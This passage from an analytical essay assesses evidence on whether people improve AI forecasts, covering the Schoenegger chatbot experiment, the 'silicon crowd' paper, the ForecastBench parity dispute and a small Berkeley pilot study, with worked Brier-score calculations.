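Nearly a thousand people took part, so chance differences between participants are a minor concern. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an online sample may be unusually familiar, or unfamiliar, with the question topics or with chatbots. They answer that Prolific's participants give better data than those on other recruitment platforms, but this doesn't address the concern, because careful participants may still differ from people who forecast for a living. For example, an analyst who follows Bitcoin already knows that its hash rate is hundreds of millions of terahashes per second, so an assistant that mainly supplies the order of magnitude would help her little.

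The number of questions is a bigger problem, and it is not among the paper's stated limitations. The team chose questions from six different fields so that the results would generalise. This variety helps, but six questions are still a small sample.

A rough calculation shows what difference this makes. Take the gap between two groups on each of the six questions, and treat the six gaps as a sample from all the questions the team might have asked. With *d̄* as their average and *s* as their standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval is

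*d̄* ± 2.57 × *s* / √6

This gives a reduction in error of between 0.02 and 0.40 for the superforecasting assistant compared with the control group. For the noisy assistant, the interval runs from an increase of 0.02 to a reduction of 0.51. The paper's intervals are less than half as wide because they allow only for new participants. The wider intervals are only a guide, since the team did not draw its questions at random, but they suggest that the superforecasting assistant would probably help on average with another set of similar questions. The evidence that the noisy one would help is slightly weaker.

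The same calculation for the difference between the two assistants gives a range from a lead of 0.34 for the superforecasting assistant to a lead of 0.42 for the noisy one. Recruiting more participants would barely narrow that range. The team would have needed dozens of questions, even if fewer people answered each one, to find out whether good forecasting advice is better than bad advice.

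## How forecasters read the study, and whether people still add to AI forecasts

Forecasters seem to have published little about the experiment itself. Daily SITREPS, a practitioner's newsletter, went through the experiment's four hypotheses, but most people who follow AI forecasting closely gave more attention to *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, a paper that Schoenegger, Park and Tetlock posted with a fourth author later in February 2024. That paper made the more striking claim that AI on its own could match a crowd of people.

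The two papers are easy to confuse because they share a lead author, a publication month and a subject. Blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten column *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) and a critique of "superhuman" forecasting claims that the startup FutureSearch published that September both discuss the silicon-crowd paper alongside a forecasting system from Berkeley, but neither evaluates the chatbot experiment.

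Some commentary on the experiment misdescribes it. *Humans + AI forecasting far outperforms either alone*, an article on the futurist Ross Dawson's website, refers to participants "with a superforecaster pedigree" who gained about as much as less experienced ones. The experiment had no such group, as its participants came from an online panel and the higher-skill half had only done better on three quick questions. The article's title is also wrong, because the experiment had no group of people forecasting alone.

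Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, make the same mistake about people working alone, although Wilson works at Metaculus and they cite the 2025 version of the Schoenegger–Tetlock paper, which no longer makes that claim. The error matters if people use the 24% to 28% figure to argue that human forecasters will keep their lead because they can use AI too. The figure comes from comparing members of the public who had different chatbots, so it doesn't measure how much a professional gains from having one.

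### AI crowds and human advice

The questions in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The researchers asked each of the 12 LLMs every question three times within 48 hours of its opening and took the median of all the answers. These medians had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the human crowd (p = .850).

The team also tested whether the two crowds were equivalent, and counted them as such if their scores were within 0.081 of each other. That margin is too wide, because someone who knew nothing about the questions could answer 50% every time and score only 0.06 worse than the human crowd.

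A second study in the same paper is closer to the chatbot experiment, but with the roles reversed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 first forecast alone, with instructions that included Tetlock and Gardner's ten commandments. The researchers then told each model the human crowd's median and asked it to revise its forecast if necessary and to weigh the risk of ignoring the crowd against the risk of relying on it too much.

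| Average Brier score | Model alone | Model after seeing the human median | Simple average of model and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The team puts the improvement from human advice at 17% to 28%. But simply averaging the model's first forecast with the crowd's did slightly better than the models' own revisions (p = .011 for GPT-4 and .001 for Claude 2). Those p-values are somewhat too small, because the calculation counts three runs on the same question as separate observations. Still, the models did no better by choosing how far to move towards the crowd than they would have by always moving halfway.

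Averaging works well for a mathematical reason. For two forecasts *a* and *b* of an event with outcome *o*,

[(*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*]² = [(*a* − *o*)² + (*b* − *o*)²]/2 − (*a* − *b*)²/4

When two forecasts are averaged, the Brier score of the result is the mean of their two scores minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts 80%, the crowd forecasts 40%, and the event happens. The model scores 0.04 and the crowd 0.36, for a mean of 0.20. Their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16, which is better than the expected score from picking one of the two at random but worse than the model's score alone.

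The formula also gives a condition for when people add something. Over many questions, averaging an AI forecast with a human one improves on the AI alone if

*B*ₕ − *B*ₐ < *G*/2

where *B*ₕ and *B*ₐ are the human and AI Brier scores and *G* is the average squared gap between their forecasts. People can therefore be worse than the AI and still improve the result, provided they are not much worse and often disagree with it. Giving the human forecast less than half the weight would let still weaker forecasters contribute.

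### The chess analogy

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that human help may matter only for a period, as it did in chess. By their account, people played much better than computers before 1994. For the next ten years, a person working with a computer could determine who won. After 2004, people were much weaker than computers. If forecasting goes the same way, pairing people with AI will stop helping once AI is better at nearly everything forecasting requires.

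People may be able to add to AI forecasts for longer than they could add to a chess computer's play. A chess player has no information about the position that the computer lacks, but a forecaster may know something that nobody has written down, such as what a minister privately intends. Such knowledge can improve even a very good AI forecast. But people have to recognise when they have it, since overriding a better forecast on a hunch makes the result worse.

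*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that leading models had better Brier scores than the Metaculus crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. A year later, the experts' lead was in dispute.

### The dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark it runs. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another LLM then analyses the models' reasoning and produces the final forecast.

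Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from published series such as share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where bets on an event produce a price that serves as its probability.

The superforecasters and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts, on 21 July 2024, according to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark's data. The AI systems have been answering new questions since then, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's:

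adjusted score = (*p* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast, *m* is the market price on the day forecasts are due, and *o* is the outcome. If the market price is 70%, the forecast is 80%, and the event happens, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters average −0.017 on the 57 market questions with known outcomes, and Cassi's system averages −0.022 on a separate, later set of questions.

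The Forecasting Research Institute tested each leading system against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were .41 for Cassi, .16 and .15 for xAI's two submissions, and .14 for Google DeepMind's. As with the silicon crowd, the tests did not detect a difference, but they do not rule out a modest gap in either direction. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

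The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only those questions. All six questions in the 2023 experiment were similar, since each asked for the value of a published statistic. If someone repeated the experiment with a leading 2026 system, the system would probably match or beat superforecasters on such questions, and most participants might do best to copy its answer.

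#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied on 24 July in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing steadily improving AI with a "frozen human baseline" from 2024. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Earlier randomised trials had found that teams did better than individuals.

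The age of the baseline matters mainly because the questions have changed, and the difficulty adjustment at least partly corrects for that. The objection about working methods is harder to answer, because matching the median of 39 people who forecast once does not show parity with a team that works on a question for weeks.

The institute had already acknowledged that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. It had also announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that another one-off round would repeat the flaw, and proposed an open competition with continual updating and questions chosen by real decision-makers.

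Good Judgment expects the best forecasts to come from superforecasters and AI together. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from early 2026, chief executive Warren Hatch argues that people will keep a role where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines rely on past data. The company also points to work that ForecastBench leaves out, such as deciding which questions to ask. It uses AI to draft questions and reports but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients.

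Its evidence includes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates. Moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by less than 0.01, so one such success is weak evidence. Good Judgment also reports that its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. That would be better evidence of superforecasters' skill, but it still wouldn't show that superforecasters with AI do better than either alone.

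#### What the market questions measure

Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems produced independent forecasts or largely repeated market prices. ForecastBench gives every entrant the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In August, Dominus compared 527 entries with the prices they had received. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone (p = .004 and .017). Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but the institute had singled out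 Cassi's system because it ranked first on largely the same data.

The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Dominus converts the results to a scale on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and higher scores are better. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Like GPT-4 and Claude 2 two years earlier, the models benefited greatly from outside forecasts but would have done better by following a simple rule.

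These market prices come at least partly from human judgement, so a good AI score on market questions may include human help. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute said that entrants on its main leaderboard have search tools, so the latest market price is the appropriate standard. The analysis is consistent with the institute's claim, because a system can match the superforecasters without clearly beating the market.

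Estimates from Metaculus data put the best human forecasters slightly ahead of the best AI systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post that prompted the institute's announcement, Alexander puts top professionals at 36 on Metaculus's scale and the best AI systems at about 31. The AI figure is a projection, which he reached by extending a trend and adding an allowance for specialised software.

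### People with and without AI

Knowing whether AI matches human forecasters would not show whether a person improves an AI forecast. Testing that requires comparing people with AI, people without it, and AI alone on the same questions. There appears to be no large randomised experiment of this kind, and none with experienced forecasters.

The closest study is a pilot that Ming (2026) reports in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. The participants were 78 students and other adults in Berkeley, who worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, which gave the pilot the unaided group that the 2023 experiment lacked, and the other 14 each used one of four LLMs. Ming does not say that the assignment was random. Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, and each member then entered a separate forecast.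 The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People with AI | 42 | 13.6 |
| – mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| – used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| – reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four LLMs alone | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 13.6 is the weighted average of the three rows below it. It implies that access to AI reduced people's errors by only about 8%, and that people with AI did much worse than AI alone. Even people who mostly adopted the AI's answer lost much of its accuracy.

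Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI and scored better than any of the four models, the best of which scored 4.6. They tended to be more curious, more intellectually humble and better at taking other people's perspectives. But Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, and the nine people may have come from as few as three teams. If those teams drew easier questions, their approach would look better than it was. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, which suggests a data error because a Brier score is a squared error and can't be negative. Ming presents the study as a pilot and is preparing a preregistered replication.

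A side experiment may help explain why the noisy assistant helped in 2023. Another 30 people used an LLM that Ming had retrained to prompt their reasoning and withhold answers. Those whom Ming classed as likely to copy an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. This fits the explanation that many people benefit from the AI's number rather than from the conversation. The evidence is weak because the group was small and the LLM was among the least capable in the study.

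*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail sales forecasts in which AI alone did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human input improved forecasts over long periods in stable conditions. Hatch's argument would suggest the reverse, although retail demand may be a poor guide to geopolitics. The paper also cites work in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but harmed the wisdom of the crowd, the effect Schoenegger and colleagues had looked for.

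The evidence for experienced forecasters is informal. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 93 questions. The professionals won clearly, and each of them outscored every individual bot. They had access to AI tools, so the contest was closer to people with AI against AI alone than to unaided people against AI. But Metaculus did not assign the tools at random, and the professionals it asked said that learning to work as a team and borrowing one another's methods had helped them more than the AI tools had.
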